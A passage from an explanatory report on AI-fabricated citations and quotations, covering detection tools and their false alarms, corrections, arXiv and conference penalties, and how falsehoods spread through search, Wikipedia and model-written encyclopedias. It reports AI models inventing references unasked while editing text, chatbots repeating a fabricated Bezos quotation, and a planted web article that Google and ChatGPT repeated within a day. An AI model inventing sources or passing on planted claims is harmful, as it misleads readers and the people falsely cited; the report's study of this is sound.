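| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 | 28 | 61% |
| 5 or more | 49 | 86% |

A paper with four flags has four chances of containing a hallucinated reference, but that explains only part of the increase. If each flag were independently right 5.45% of the time, about 20% of papers with four flags would contain a hallucination. The actual share was three times that, because an author who has pasted in one invented reference has often pasted in several. Still, two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags, so a reviewer who checked only the papers with the most flags would miss most of the affected ones.

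### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate tool raises mostly false alarms when fabricated citations are rare. Suppose a conference's papers contain 10,000 references, of which 40 are fabricated, a rate of 0.4%, which is close to the estimate for arXiv. Suppose a tool catches 95% of the fabricated references and wrongly flags 1.5% of the real ones. The tool's two rates are assumptions, not measurements.

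The tool catches 38 of the 40 fabricated references, but it also flags 1.5% of the 9,960 real ones, or about 149, so only about one in five of its 187 flags is correct. An organizer who rejected every paper with a flag would mostly be rejecting papers whose flagged references are real but missing from a database.

The flags are still useful. At ten minutes per reference, one person would need almost 1,700 hours to look up all 10,000, but only about 31 to look up the 187 flagged ones.

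A second check helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose a person looks for each flagged reference in the named journal, recognizes all 38 fabrications, and wrongly rejects 2% of the real ones. A second program that searches the same databases as the first might repeat 80% of the false alarms, because a paper missing from those databases will be missing again.

| Check | Fabricated references flagged | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
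|---|---|---|---|
| First tool only | 38 | 149 | 20% |
| Then a person looks in the journals | 38 | 3 | 93% |
| Then a second program searches the same databases | 38 | 120 | 24% |

Agreement between two programs can therefore be very weak evidence. Neither kind of second check catches the two fabricated references that the first tool missed, because nobody rechecks them.

How reliable a flag is depends on where the list came from as well as on the tool. The same tool's flags would be far more reliable on a list pasted from a chatbot. If 40 of 100 references were fabricated, it would catch 38 and wrongly flag about one, so nearly every flag would be right. On the South African list, with six false references among 67, it would flag six or seven, most of them correctly.

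### How accurate the tools are in practice

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, authors and identifiers as well as works they couldn't verify.

| Tool | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
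| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problem references. HalRef did worst on real references, perhaps because it is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences.

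Other AI tools have similar trouble. The Decoder reported that in the CiteAudit test, commercial models such as GPT-5.2 detected many forgeries but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations.

These false alarm rates are far above the assumed 1.5%. If RefChecker flagged half of all real references at a conference, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. But Russinovich and colleagues usually found likely hallucinations in under 1% of references, so RefChecker can't be that inaccurate when only those are counted. Badalova and Mayr most likely counted milder warnings as well, and three documents are too few for a precise estimate. Users should therefore find out what a tool's flag means before acting on it. RefChecker's "could not verify" means the databases have no record of the reference, while its "likely" verdict comes after a web search.

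The tools' remaining weaknesses are mostly practical, such as databases that lack many works and errors in extracting text from PDFs. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are useful for a first screening but that a person should check every flag. They also warn against using general AI text detectors for this, because those don't look up references.

A tool that raises many false alarms can still be worth running on a single manuscript. If it flags half of 50 references, the writer has 25 to look up, which is an afternoon's work. An organizer with thousands of papers needs a much lower rate of false alarms.

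### What no lookup catches

All five tools compare a reference's details with a record and never read the cited work, so they can't detect unsupported citations.

People also make this kind of error without AI. Jeremiah mentions an estimate that authors copy many citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the works, and a meta-analysis that found that medical articles commonly misreport their sources. Zhao and colleagues think such errors outnumber citations of nonexistent works, and they describe detecting them as an open problem.

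Every stage of the task is harder than a lookup. The software has to work out which claim a citation is attached to, which is difficult when one sentence makes three claims and ends with two references. It needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. It then has to find the relevant passage and judge whether "may" in the source justifies "will" in the paper. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues propose a way to evaluate the citations in reports that AI research agents write from hundreds of web pages. They argue that existing methods either rely on the model to cite accurately or don't check whether a source is accessible, relevant and consistent with the claim.

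There is no reliable general figure for how many unsupported citations current tools catch. Unsupported citations are probably much more common than fabricated ones, which would change the arithmetic of false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 citations were unsupported, and that a tool caught 70% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 1,600 flags, of which 700, or 44%, would be right. That is a higher share than in the earlier example, even though this tool is much less accurate. But checking each flag would mean reading part of a paper, not just looking up a title, and the tool would still miss 300 unsupported citations.

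Software is more useful here for finding passages than for judging whether they support a claim. As with quotations, a checker can ask a model to find the relevant passage, here the one that comes closest to supporting the claim, and then read it in the source. If the model finds nothing, the citation may still be sound, since the support may be in a table or spread over several pages, but the checker should read that work before others. When time is limited, the checker should use this method on the citations the argument depends on, such as the source for a probability of catastrophe or for what a model did in an experiment.

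## Correcting the record and deciding who is responsible

People who have read or copied a false quotation may never return to the page it came from, so changing that page is only part of a correction. A publisher that corrects an error well will:

1. Repeat the false line and mark it as false, so that anyone who searches for the words also finds the correction.
2. Tell the person credited with it.
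3. Explain how it got in. If a chatbot altered one quotation during editing, it may have altered others, and a notice that mentions only "an editing error" gives readers no reason to suspect this.
4. Trace copies, excerpts and articles that rely on it.
5. Keep the original available, with a notice at the top.

The fourth step is easy to overlook. For example, the revised edition of Rosenbaum's book doesn't change the excerpt on Wired's site. The Transmitter's *Article defending private equity involvement in autism services retracted* describes a journal that went further, retracting an article and also publishing an erratum to the introduction of the special issue in which it appeared. Reporters could not find the titles of 22 of the article's 36 references in the cited journals or through Google.

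### What each kind of correction leaves behind

| Response | What a reader of the publisher's copy sees | What stays in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraction | The original with a notice, if the publisher keeps it online | Copies, and later works that cite it |
| Corrected edition | The right wording, with a note if the publisher adds one | Copies and excerpts of the earlier edition |
| Silent edit | The right wording and no sign of a change | Copies of the old text, with no notice to compare them with |

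A silent edit is the quickest option but the worst, because someone who copied the quotation earlier and now finds it missing can't tell whether the publisher found it false or just shortened the article. Deleting the whole page, as the Arabian Post did, has the same drawback.

A corrected edition is a good choice for a book because it preserves the sound parts of a long work. But anyone who bought the first edition of Rosenbaum's book still has the faulty quotations and may never hear about the second.

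A full retraction, like Ars Technica's, gives the clearest warning, but that warning doesn't reach the works that cite the original. The flyingpenguin blog post *Integrity Breach* describes a flawed study on ChatGPT in education that Springer Nature retracted in April 2026, almost a year after publication. By then 504 other works had cited it, including 262 in the publisher's own journals, and those citations carried no warning.

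Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and found 2,810 with at least one fabricated reference, and publishers had not responded to 98.4% of those, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. That leaves about 45 papers with a response of any kind. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that publishers had corrected or retracted none of the errors. These statements can both be true if the few responses did not include a correction or retraction.

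Some of those publishers may not have known about the errors, but publishers don't always correct the errors they know about. In November 2025 the DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences published a paper that cited a nonexistent Nature article, supposedly by a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions. The publisher flagged the paper (Retraction Watch, *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference*), but a year later the journal still hadn't updated it (Retraction Watch, *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*, 2026).

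### Telling the people who were falsely cited

Disability Studies Quarterly did much better. In early 2026 a reader told the journal that an article it had published two weeks earlier cited them for something they never wrote. *Editors' Introduction* (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026) describes the response. The editors confirmed the error, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more false citations. The author admitted using AI to generate references to bolster the article. The editors retracted the article and wrote to the scholars it had falsely cited.

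Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, was one of the six. The editor in chief emailed her on March 31 to apologize and tell her about the retraction. She praised the editor for taking this extra step and said she suspected that most hallucinated citations are never discovered, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

A scholar who gets such an email can search for the false title to see whether other papers have copied it, and write to those journals too. They can remove the title from their online profile if an index has added it, and tell anyone who asks for a copy that the paper doesn't exist. They can also check what claim the article used their name to support. That could matter a great deal in writing about AI risk, where a false citation might make a researcher appear to endorse a forecast they reject.

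People who don't get an email about a fabricated citation to their work find out by luck. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a reference to a Nature article under his name (Nature, 2026). Its title resembled that of a preprint he posted in 2021 but never formally published, and the DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

### How many false references get past moderators and journals

Correction matters because the checks before publication miss most false references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations pass arXiv's moderation, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints survive into the published version. Yet by August 2025, the rate of nonexistent citations was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted.

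Moderators reject the worst papers but still let most false references through, because they accept far more papers than they reject. Suppose they reject six papers in every 100, and that accepted papers average 0.1 false references each and rejected ones 0.45. The 94 accepted papers then contain 9.4 false references and the six rejected ones 2.7, so 78% of the false references get through. Moderators also don't set out to audit reference lists. They catch false references mainly because papers that contain them tend to have other problems.

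Journals did no better at catching fabricated references. The 14.7% that disappeared between preprint and publication can't all be credited to editors and reviewers, since authors also revise their own reference lists.

A journal's standing is also a weak guide. The top tenth of biomedical journals by impact had markedly lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher ones, but among the rest the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

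The timing of a check also matters. At Disability Studies Quarterly, the author added all of the false citations after the first round of peer review, so even a perfect check of the original submission would have missed them. The journal now requires a DOI link for every reference that has one, so that copyeditors can check the final version.

### Does one false citation discredit a paper?

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote in May 2026 that if authors clearly didn't check what a language model gave them, "we can't trust anything in the paper", as 404 Media reported. But the NeurIPS board had said in January that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The board added, in a full statement that Goldman reproduces, that working out what the false references imply would take "significantly more effort".

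In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) replied that a conference should treat an invented reference as seriously as an invented experimental result, because both are supposed to support the paper's claims. She thinks this applies regardless of how many references are false or how likely the conclusions are to be right. She argues that authors who don't check their references either don't understand the errors models make or don't care enough about the facts, and that machine learning researchers have little excuse for not understanding those errors.

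Hullman also gives the best example for the other side. A friend who was rushing to meet a deadline gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a paper that doesn't exist, listing the friend as an author alongside several renowned researchers, and the friend submitted the false reference with the rest.

The board and Dietterich are partly answering different questions. The board is right about results that a reader can verify independently, such as a proof. Dietterich is asking whether the authors checked their work, and a false reference is good but not conclusive evidence that they didn't. Suppose one author in five is careless, and that false references appear in 10% of careless authors' papers and 1% of careful authors' papers. Careless authors would then have written 71% of the papers with a false reference. Several false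 references in one paper would be much stronger evidence, so the number matters, contrary to what Hullman says.

Her argument is more convincing for texts that rely on their sources for evidence. A policy report on AI risk may contain no experiment or proof of its own. If the study behind its central claim doesn't exist, correcting the reference list leaves the claim unsupported.

### The rules at arXiv and the AI conferences

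Despite the board's statement, the main venues now all treat hallucinated citations as misconduct by the authors.

| Venue | How it classes a hallucinated citation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Evidence that the authors didn't check a model's output | One-year suspension, sometimes with conditions afterward |
| ICLR 2026 | Violation of its Code of Ethics | Rejection, with a right of appeal |
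| ACL 2026 | Violation of its publication ethics policy | Rejection, even after acceptance |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Violation of its Code of Conduct | No fixed penalty |

Accounts of the arXiv penalty differ. Dietterich announced it on X as a one-year ban, after which a peer-reviewed venue must accept any paper before the author can post it on arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder penalty to CERN Courier (2026), saying that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year and that only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. He also said the threshold for the penalty was "incontrovertible evidence". The magazine describes the change as stricter enforcement of existing policies.

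ICLR warned authors in November 2025 that it would reject papers with hallucinated references without a full review. Its software raised many false alarms, such as when authors translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before ICLR could reject it (ICLR, 2026). The conference rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions without a full review, but that total includes papers rejected for other violations.

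ACL acted later in the process and more harshly. While checking the final versions of accepted papers, it found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works, and it rejected them all after experts confirmed the errors. ACL acknowledged that some authors might already have booked travel. Its executive then decided that these authors must resubmit through the normal process.

NeurIPS (2026) makes authors responsible for every reference, whatever tools they use. Its handbook says that breaches of the conference's separate Code of Ethics can lead to penalties as severe as revoking a paper's publication, but it doesn't say what happens to an author whose paper contains one false citation.

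Some academics consider such penalties too harsh. Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* reports that Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, drew harsh criticism online for comparing hallucinated references to a speeding offense that shouldn't bring "the death penalty". Others doubt that the penalties will work. Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Most false references currently pass moderation, so an author who includes one has a good chance of escaping punishment, and those who are caught may feel they were punished at random.

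#### A proposal to require fewer references

In August 2026 the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, suggested embedding each reference's official DOI record in the paper so that software can compare the reference with the record. He then argued that this technical fix doesn't address the real problem. It would expose invented works but not citations that fail to support the claims they accompany.

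Spinellis thinks the deeper problem is that journals and conferences expect long reference lists as a sign of scholarship. A long list used to suggest that the author had read widely, because compiling it took effort. Now anyone can generate one in seconds, so it is no longer good evidence of reading. He proposes that venues ask only for references that a paper needs for attribution, evidence or novelty, and points out that Einstein's paper on special relativity has no references. He also proposes replacing the customary survey of earlier work with a saved record of an AI-assisted literature search.

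Einstein had a far smaller literature to cite, so that example is weak support. The proposal itself is more sensible, since an author with 15 references is more likely to check them all than one with 60. But it would help least where a false reference does the most harm. The source for a claim about AI risk is evidence, so it would stay on the list, and someone would still have to check it.

### Author, publisher or toolmaker

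The venues' rules all hold authors responsible, and there is a strong case for this. Authors know where each reference came from, can look it up in minutes, and take credit for the paper. arXiv normally holds every co-author who agreed to be listed responsible too. That gives each of them a reason to check the references, though it can punish someone who had no part in them. In very large collaborations, arXiv lets the group identify and discipline the person responsible. Kyunghyun Cho, a prominent AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologized for fabricated references in a NeurIPS paper he co-authored, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

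But relying on authors alone has not worked. Zhao and colleagues found more false references among less experienced authors, who know the literature less well and are less likely to notice a title that doesn't exist. Experienced authors also miss false references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that the coeditors and deputy editor of the Journal of Further and Higher Education published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. They could not explain how the references got there, and their publisher retracted the editorial in November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

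Undark's *Scientific Journals Need Dedicated Fact-Checkers* (2026) argues that publishers should do more of the checking. The chemist Brett Pollard and his colleagues found around 20 papers that cited drinking-water standards which, they say, the World Health Organization and the US Environmental Protection Agency never issued. Some of the citations predated ChatGPT. Pollard felt that policing them wasn't really his job, but he didn't want the error to become accepted fact, so his team wrote a paper describing it.

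A conference can limit reference checks to the papers it accepts, using software first and people afterward. ACL's experience weakens the usual objection that checking takes too much work, although checking every reference by hand would be hopeless for the 21,575 valid submissions NeurIPS received to its main track in 2025. Publishers also control the official copy of a paper, so even an author who admits the error can't attach a notice to it without their help.

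Toolmakers mostly leave the checking to users, and Zhao and colleagues note that developers advise people to verify what their models produce. The argument for this is that a developer can't know whether someone will publish an answer or just read it. But developers do decide how a tool handles references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from specialized academic search tools and concluded that such tools almost never invent a work, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Some errors remained, including real papers cited for claims they don't support. A warning to verify the output doesn't fully excuse a company that chooses to sell a research assistant without this kind of citation check.

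The case for holding toolmakers responsible is strongest when the user never asked for a reference. Topaz told CBS News that an AI app inserted a fake citation while he was using it to polish one of his own papers. Peer reviewers missed it through several rounds before an editor noticed. Topaz still had a duty to check the paper before submitting it, but a user who asks for better prose has much less reason to expect a new source than one who asks for references.

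## What happens when fabricated lines reach search engines, encyclopedias and training data

If a correction doesn't reach every copy of a fabricated line, a chatbot can still repeat the line through retrieval or training. With retrieval, software finds a page containing the line and the model repeats it, sometimes within hours of the page's publication. With training, a developer has to collect the page and keep it after filtering, and the model has to learn the line from it. That takes months, and models probably never learn most false lines this way.

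If a chatbot found a false quotation by searching the web, correcting the page can change its next answer, but a model that learned the quotation in training can go on repeating it after every copy has gone. A checker can often tell where the quotation came from by turning off web search and asking again, or by comparing dates, since a model can't have learned a quotation that first appeared after its training data ended.

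### The false Bezos quotation about water

In June 2026 a parody account invented a quotation and attributed it to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, and within days chatbots were repeating it. The quotation opens with "Biological limits are real, but digital potential is infinite", then argues that data centers need cooling water more than people need comfort, because a superintelligence will solve the shortage. It ends with a call to "prioritize the intelligence that will save us over the biology that slows us down".

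| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 17 | Bezos spoke at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris |
| June 18 | BPD News, an Instagram account, posted the false quotation |
| June 19 | ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported it as genuine |
| June 20 | IBTimes UK published a version without quotation marks |
| By June 22 | ThePrint had corrected its article |
| October 15 | Fact-checkers were still debunking the quotation |

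BPD News calls itself satirical in its profile, but that label wasn't visible on every post, according to Open's *Bezos e la frase sull'acqua da dare all'AI invece che agli umani* (2026). The account's profile picture imitates the BBC's logo. Someone who saw only the image and caption could easily have taken them for news.

Checking the quotation was simple because the Associated Press had filmed the whole panel. For *Jeff Bezos Did NOT Say Water Should Be Prioritized For Data Centers* (2026), Lead Stories searched the automatic transcript for five phrases from the post, found none, and then watched the recording. The word "water" came up three times in 49 minutes, always in a different context from the quotation. Several ThePrint readers had already commented that the quotations weren't in the video its article linked to.

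ThePrint changed the headline, removed the quotation and added a note to *AI is not a threat, it will create more jobs* (2026). In the note, ThePrint admits that the earlier version "wrongly quoted Jeff Bezos" but doesn't repeat the false words, so someone who searches for them won't find the correction. The first reader to comment repeated them as "the important quote they removed". Software that fetches the whole page could therefore pick up the false quotation from the comment, with nothing beside it to identify it as false.

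The correction also left copies of the quotation unchanged. The trade site Techstrong.it was still presenting it as genuine on August 21, two months later. IBTimes UK's *'People Need Water Too!'* reported that Bezos had called human consumption "the larger issue", without quoting the false line. A search for the original wording won't find that article, although its claim comes from the same fabricated quotation.

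Joshi's *How to breathe air when we're drowning in big tech's slop* records how five chatbots treated the quotation around the time of ThePrint's correction. Claude, Mistral and Ecosia AI repeated it as genuine. Gemini had apparently found a page that called it fake, but combined this with a New Indian Express article claiming that Bezos's words merely lacked context. Only ChatGPT identified the quotation as fabricated. This was one writer's informal test, but the quotation was only days old, so the chatbots must have found it by searching.

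Joshi also considers it "close to certain" that a chatbot caused ThePrint's original error by passing on the parody as fact. ThePrint didn't answer Joshi's question about this before the post appeared. The theory is plausible, but the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, because a hurried reporter could have copied a post with a BBC-style logo without using a chatbot.

A chatbot's answer should improve as fact-checks accumulate. If it reads five random pages that mention the quotation, and one in ten such pages is a fact-check, it has a 41% chance of reading at least one fact-check. If half the pages are fact-checks, the chance is 97%. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, which could raise or lower these chances. But as Gemini's answer shows, finding a fact-check isn't enough if the model treats it as one side of a dispute.

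Fact-checks can also contain errors. Tom's Guide's *That viral Jeff Bezos quote about AI and water isn't real* correctly rejects the quotation but reports that Bezos discussed AI's water consumption at the event and put it "into a broader context". That conflicts with what Lead Stories found in the transcript and recording. A chatbot that relied on Tom's Guide would reject the false quotation but still attribute to Bezos a position on water that he didn't take at the event.

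### A planted article about hot dogs

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily someone could plant a falsehood. He published an article on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which ranked him first based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* gives the time this took as about 20 minutes. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours.

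The trick worked partly because nobody else had written about journalists who eat hot dogs, so a question about them led to Germain's page. A question about Plato's main ideas leads to many pages that agree, so one false page makes little difference.

A newly invented quotation has the same advantage, even if the speaker is famous. There are thousands of pages about Geoffrey Hinton, but until someone checks a false quotation attributed to him, the only pages containing its exact words will present it as genuine. If a user pastes the line into a chatbot and asks whether Hinton said it, the chatbot's search is likely to find those pages.

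A link to the source helps only if the user opens it. Germain said that Google's traffic to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for some kinds of searches since the company introduced AI Overviews. A user who reads only the summary may never learn that the source was one man's personal website.

Planting a claim doesn't always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put her first instead, but the chatbot she was trying to influence still named Germain. His explanation is that more pages supported his claim by then, including his BBC article, which repeated the claim while calling it false. If he is right, a fact-check can make a chatbot more likely to repeat the false claim it corrects.

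That explanation rests on one failed attempt. It's also possible that Google and OpenAI had made it harder to plant new claims, since both had told Germain they were working on the problem. Any fix was incomplete, though, because Google's AI Overview repeated another of Germain's inventions when the host searched for "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" during the interview.

A correction should still quote the false line, but identify it as false in the same sentence. Retrieval software may give the model only a short passage, which could leave out a warning three paragraphs earlier.

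### Search entries for works that don't exist

Fabricated citations can also become entries in Google Scholar. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar can't match to any document, it may create a citation-only entry, which has a title and a count of the papers that cite it but no text to open. A later author who searches for the title finds the entry, takes it as confirmation that the work exists and copies the reference, which raises the count. Many citation-only entries belong to real books and old articles that aren't online, so such an entry doesn't show whether the work exists.

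Zhao and colleagues measured what share of the references they could not trace to a real publication was already listed in Google Scholar as works cited by other papers. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

This growth makes false references harder to count as well as to recognize. Because Zhao and colleagues treated titles cited by several papers as real, their method is less likely to catch a fabrication as more papers cite it. They warn that the buildup of false entries may weaken the means of detecting them.

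For a reader with one doubtful reference, a high citation count is therefore no evidence that the work exists.

### Wikipedia's rules

Fabricated lines in Wikipedia can spread through search tools, which often use it, and through language models, which developers train on it. On March 20, 2026, the volunteer editors of the English edition adopted a stricter rule on AI-written text, as reported in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. More than 40 editors discussed the change, and a large majority supported it, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The previous guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch, so editors could still add AI-written paragraphs to existing articles.

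Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces the new wording on large language models (LLMs): "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". The two exceptions are that editors may have a model suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, if they review the changes and the model adds no content, and that they may use one for translation.

The copyediting exception carries some risk for quotations, since Steven Rosenbaum blamed this kind of editing for many of the false quotations in his book. The rule includes a warning that a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. An editor who heeds this warning has to check the quotations against their sources again after accepting any suggestions.

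Invented references also break an older Wikipedia rule that readers must be able to verify content from published sources, whoever wrote it. In August 2025 the English edition introduced a faster way to delete articles that appear to be unreviewed AI output, and nonexistent references are among the signs editors look for. Writing style alone isn't enough to justify punishing an editor. IBTimes Singapore's *No AI Writing Allowed* quotes the policy's caveat that some people write like a language model.

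These rules apply only to the English edition. The German edition had already adopted a comprehensive ban, with almost two-thirds of participants in favor, according to Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Other editions set their own rules, so a false quotation that editors remove from one may remain in another.

#### How much AI-written text gets in, and how often it fails

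Ellia Lebleu, a founding member of the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, worked with the detection company Pangram to estimate how much new Wikipedia material is AI-written. Pangram's software flagged about 20% of new English Wikipedia articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*. Lebleu considers these figures a very conservative minimum because the software raised no false alarms when tested on Wikipedia text from before ChatGPT.

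Lebleu suggests that the fall may have happened because the new rules are working or because model output is getting harder to detect. The March rule can explain only part of a fall measured in early 2026, since most of that period came before it. The faster deletions introduced in August 2025 could also have discouraged people.

The Pangram figures don't show how often the text fails verification, and the only evidence on that is Lebleu's experience as an editor. Lebleu finds invented references much rarer than before, because models can now search for real sources, but describes citations that don't support the text as "extremely commonplace". That fits the tests in which models found real papers but claimed more than the papers supported. Lebleu's account is one editor's impression, so it gives no failure rate to apply to a particular article.

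The change also makes an editor's work slower, since only reading the source exposes an unsupported citation.

### Encyclopedias written by models

Elon Musk's Grokipedia takes the opposite approach to Wikipedia's. Its developer, xAI, has not disclosed how it produces the articles. In LLMpedia, a much more open research project in Dresden, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write roughly 1.3 million articles from memory to find out what the models had learned. They published the prompts, the articles and the results of their checks.

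The process started with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model wrote an article about Bush and marked the terms that deserved their own articles, then wrote those articles, and so on. To check an article, software extracted up to ten factual claims and fetched evidence using only the subject's name. Another model then labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle from the evidence.

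| Articles checked against Wikipedia | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, random sample | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, two links from the start | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, six links from the start | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| LLMpedia, heavily edited Wikipedia subjects | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Grokipedia, the same subjects | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |

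These figures cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, which was true of 57% of the random sample.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is missing evidence, not error, because so few claims were contradicted. That is reasonable for dates and places, but not for quotations. Wikipedia's article on a person almost never lists things the person didn't say, so an invented quotation would normally count as unverifiable, not contradicted. The rate of contradicted claims could therefore be low even if many quotations were false.

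Among these studies, only the comparison with Grokipedia measures Grokipedia's accuracy directly, and the developers of the other encyclopedia ran it. It used the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles that also had a Grokipedia version. These subjects are unusually well documented, so both encyclopedias are probably less accurate on a little-known AI researcher. When Saeed and Razniewski checked the articles against selected websites instead of Wikipedia, the gap in the share of supported claims narrowed from 6.9 percentage points to 2.9.

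The difference is bigger for someone reading a whole article because Grokipedia's articles are longer, averaging 7,376 words to LLMpedia's 2,016. Assuming one factual claim every 25 words, a typical Grokipedia article would have about 295 claims, of which Wikipedia would contradict five. A typical LLMpedia article would have about 81, of which Wikipedia would contradict fewer than one.

Grokipedia's wording was also much closer to Wikipedia's, with a similarity score of 0.49 compared with 0.26 for LLMpedia. Saeed and Razniewski take this as a sign that Grokipedia rewrites retrieved text. If so, finding a quotation in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia is only weak evidence that it is genuine, since one may have copied it from the other.

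#### Two articles about Eliezer Yudkowsky

LLMpedia has articles on people known for their views on AI risk, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote one version of his article, and GPT-5-mini wrote another. Both carry a notice that a model wrote them from memory and that they may contain hallucinations. Neither attributes any quotations to him or has any references.

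Readers can't easily check even an important claim without references. The DeepSeek version lists Stephen Hawking among the leading figures who have cited Yudkowsky's ideas, but gives no reference for this. A writer who repeated it would be claiming a famous physicist's support without evidence.

The two versions also describe his education differently. According to DeepSeek's version, he left school after the eighth grade and didn't attend university. In GPT-5-mini's LLMpedia article, he "did not complete a conventional graduate program". Both can be true, but the second statement would lead most readers to assume he had a college degree. An audit that scores one claim at a time could mark the second statement as supported.

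Saeed and Razniewski (2026) warn in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the website, that an article's presence is not evidence that its subject exists. They audited 2,010 subjects, or about one article in 650. Their license lets anyone reuse the articles, and a copy on another site may not include the warning, just as the Bezos post spread without its satire label.

### Does published fabrication train the next model?

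Zhao and colleagues argue for a feedback loop in which models invent references, authors publish them in open papers, and new models trained on those papers learn the inventions as facts. They note that developers often train on the same open collections that the study audited. They estimate that those collections were gaining about 12,700 nonexistent references a month by August 2025.

They support this by citing *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which introduced many people to model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous one's output for several generations. Rare material disappeared first, and eventually the text stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list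 of jackrabbits.

That experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast, because it replaced nearly all the human text with recycled output. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each generation, the damage was minor. Developers can also keep their old data and add to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) worked out the difference for linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the error after n generations is n times what it was after one. If each generation's output is added to everything that came before, the error is at most

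1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original. After ten generations, that is 10 times the original error with replacement, but only about 1.55 times with accumulation. However long the process runs, the second figure never exceeds about 1.64, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The paper found the same pattern in experiments with small language models.

Neither side of this debate settles what happens to a false quotation. Collapse is a loss of rare material, so repeated training on model output would tend to erase any quotation that appears only once, whether false or genuine. The more likely harm is that a model loses what someone really said in an obscure interview and makes up a quotation when asked. The reply's bound on average error doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't learned one particular falsehood.

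#### Models rarely repeat the fabrications already in print

Topaz and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because 50 of the passages they gave the 26 models had originally contained a fabricated reference. If the models had learned those fabrications, the surrounding text should have been a strong cue to repeat them.

When the models fabricated a reference, they usually invented a new one and almost never repeated a false one that had already been published. Their titles had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published false titles, on a scale where 1 is identical. Different titles on the same medical subject can score that high just from shared words and letters. The identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

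This is good evidence against the simplest version of the loop, but some of the models date from as early as 2023 and can't have learned references published after their training. None of them could search the web, so the result doesn't apply to retrieval. Topaz and colleagues also caution that the low overlap doesn't prove how the models produced their answers.

The number of copies probably explains much of the result. An invented reference typically appears in one paper, and Naser found that different models rarely invent the same title. The 12,700 false references a month are therefore mostly different from one another, with one or two copies each, so a model has little opportunity to learn any of them.

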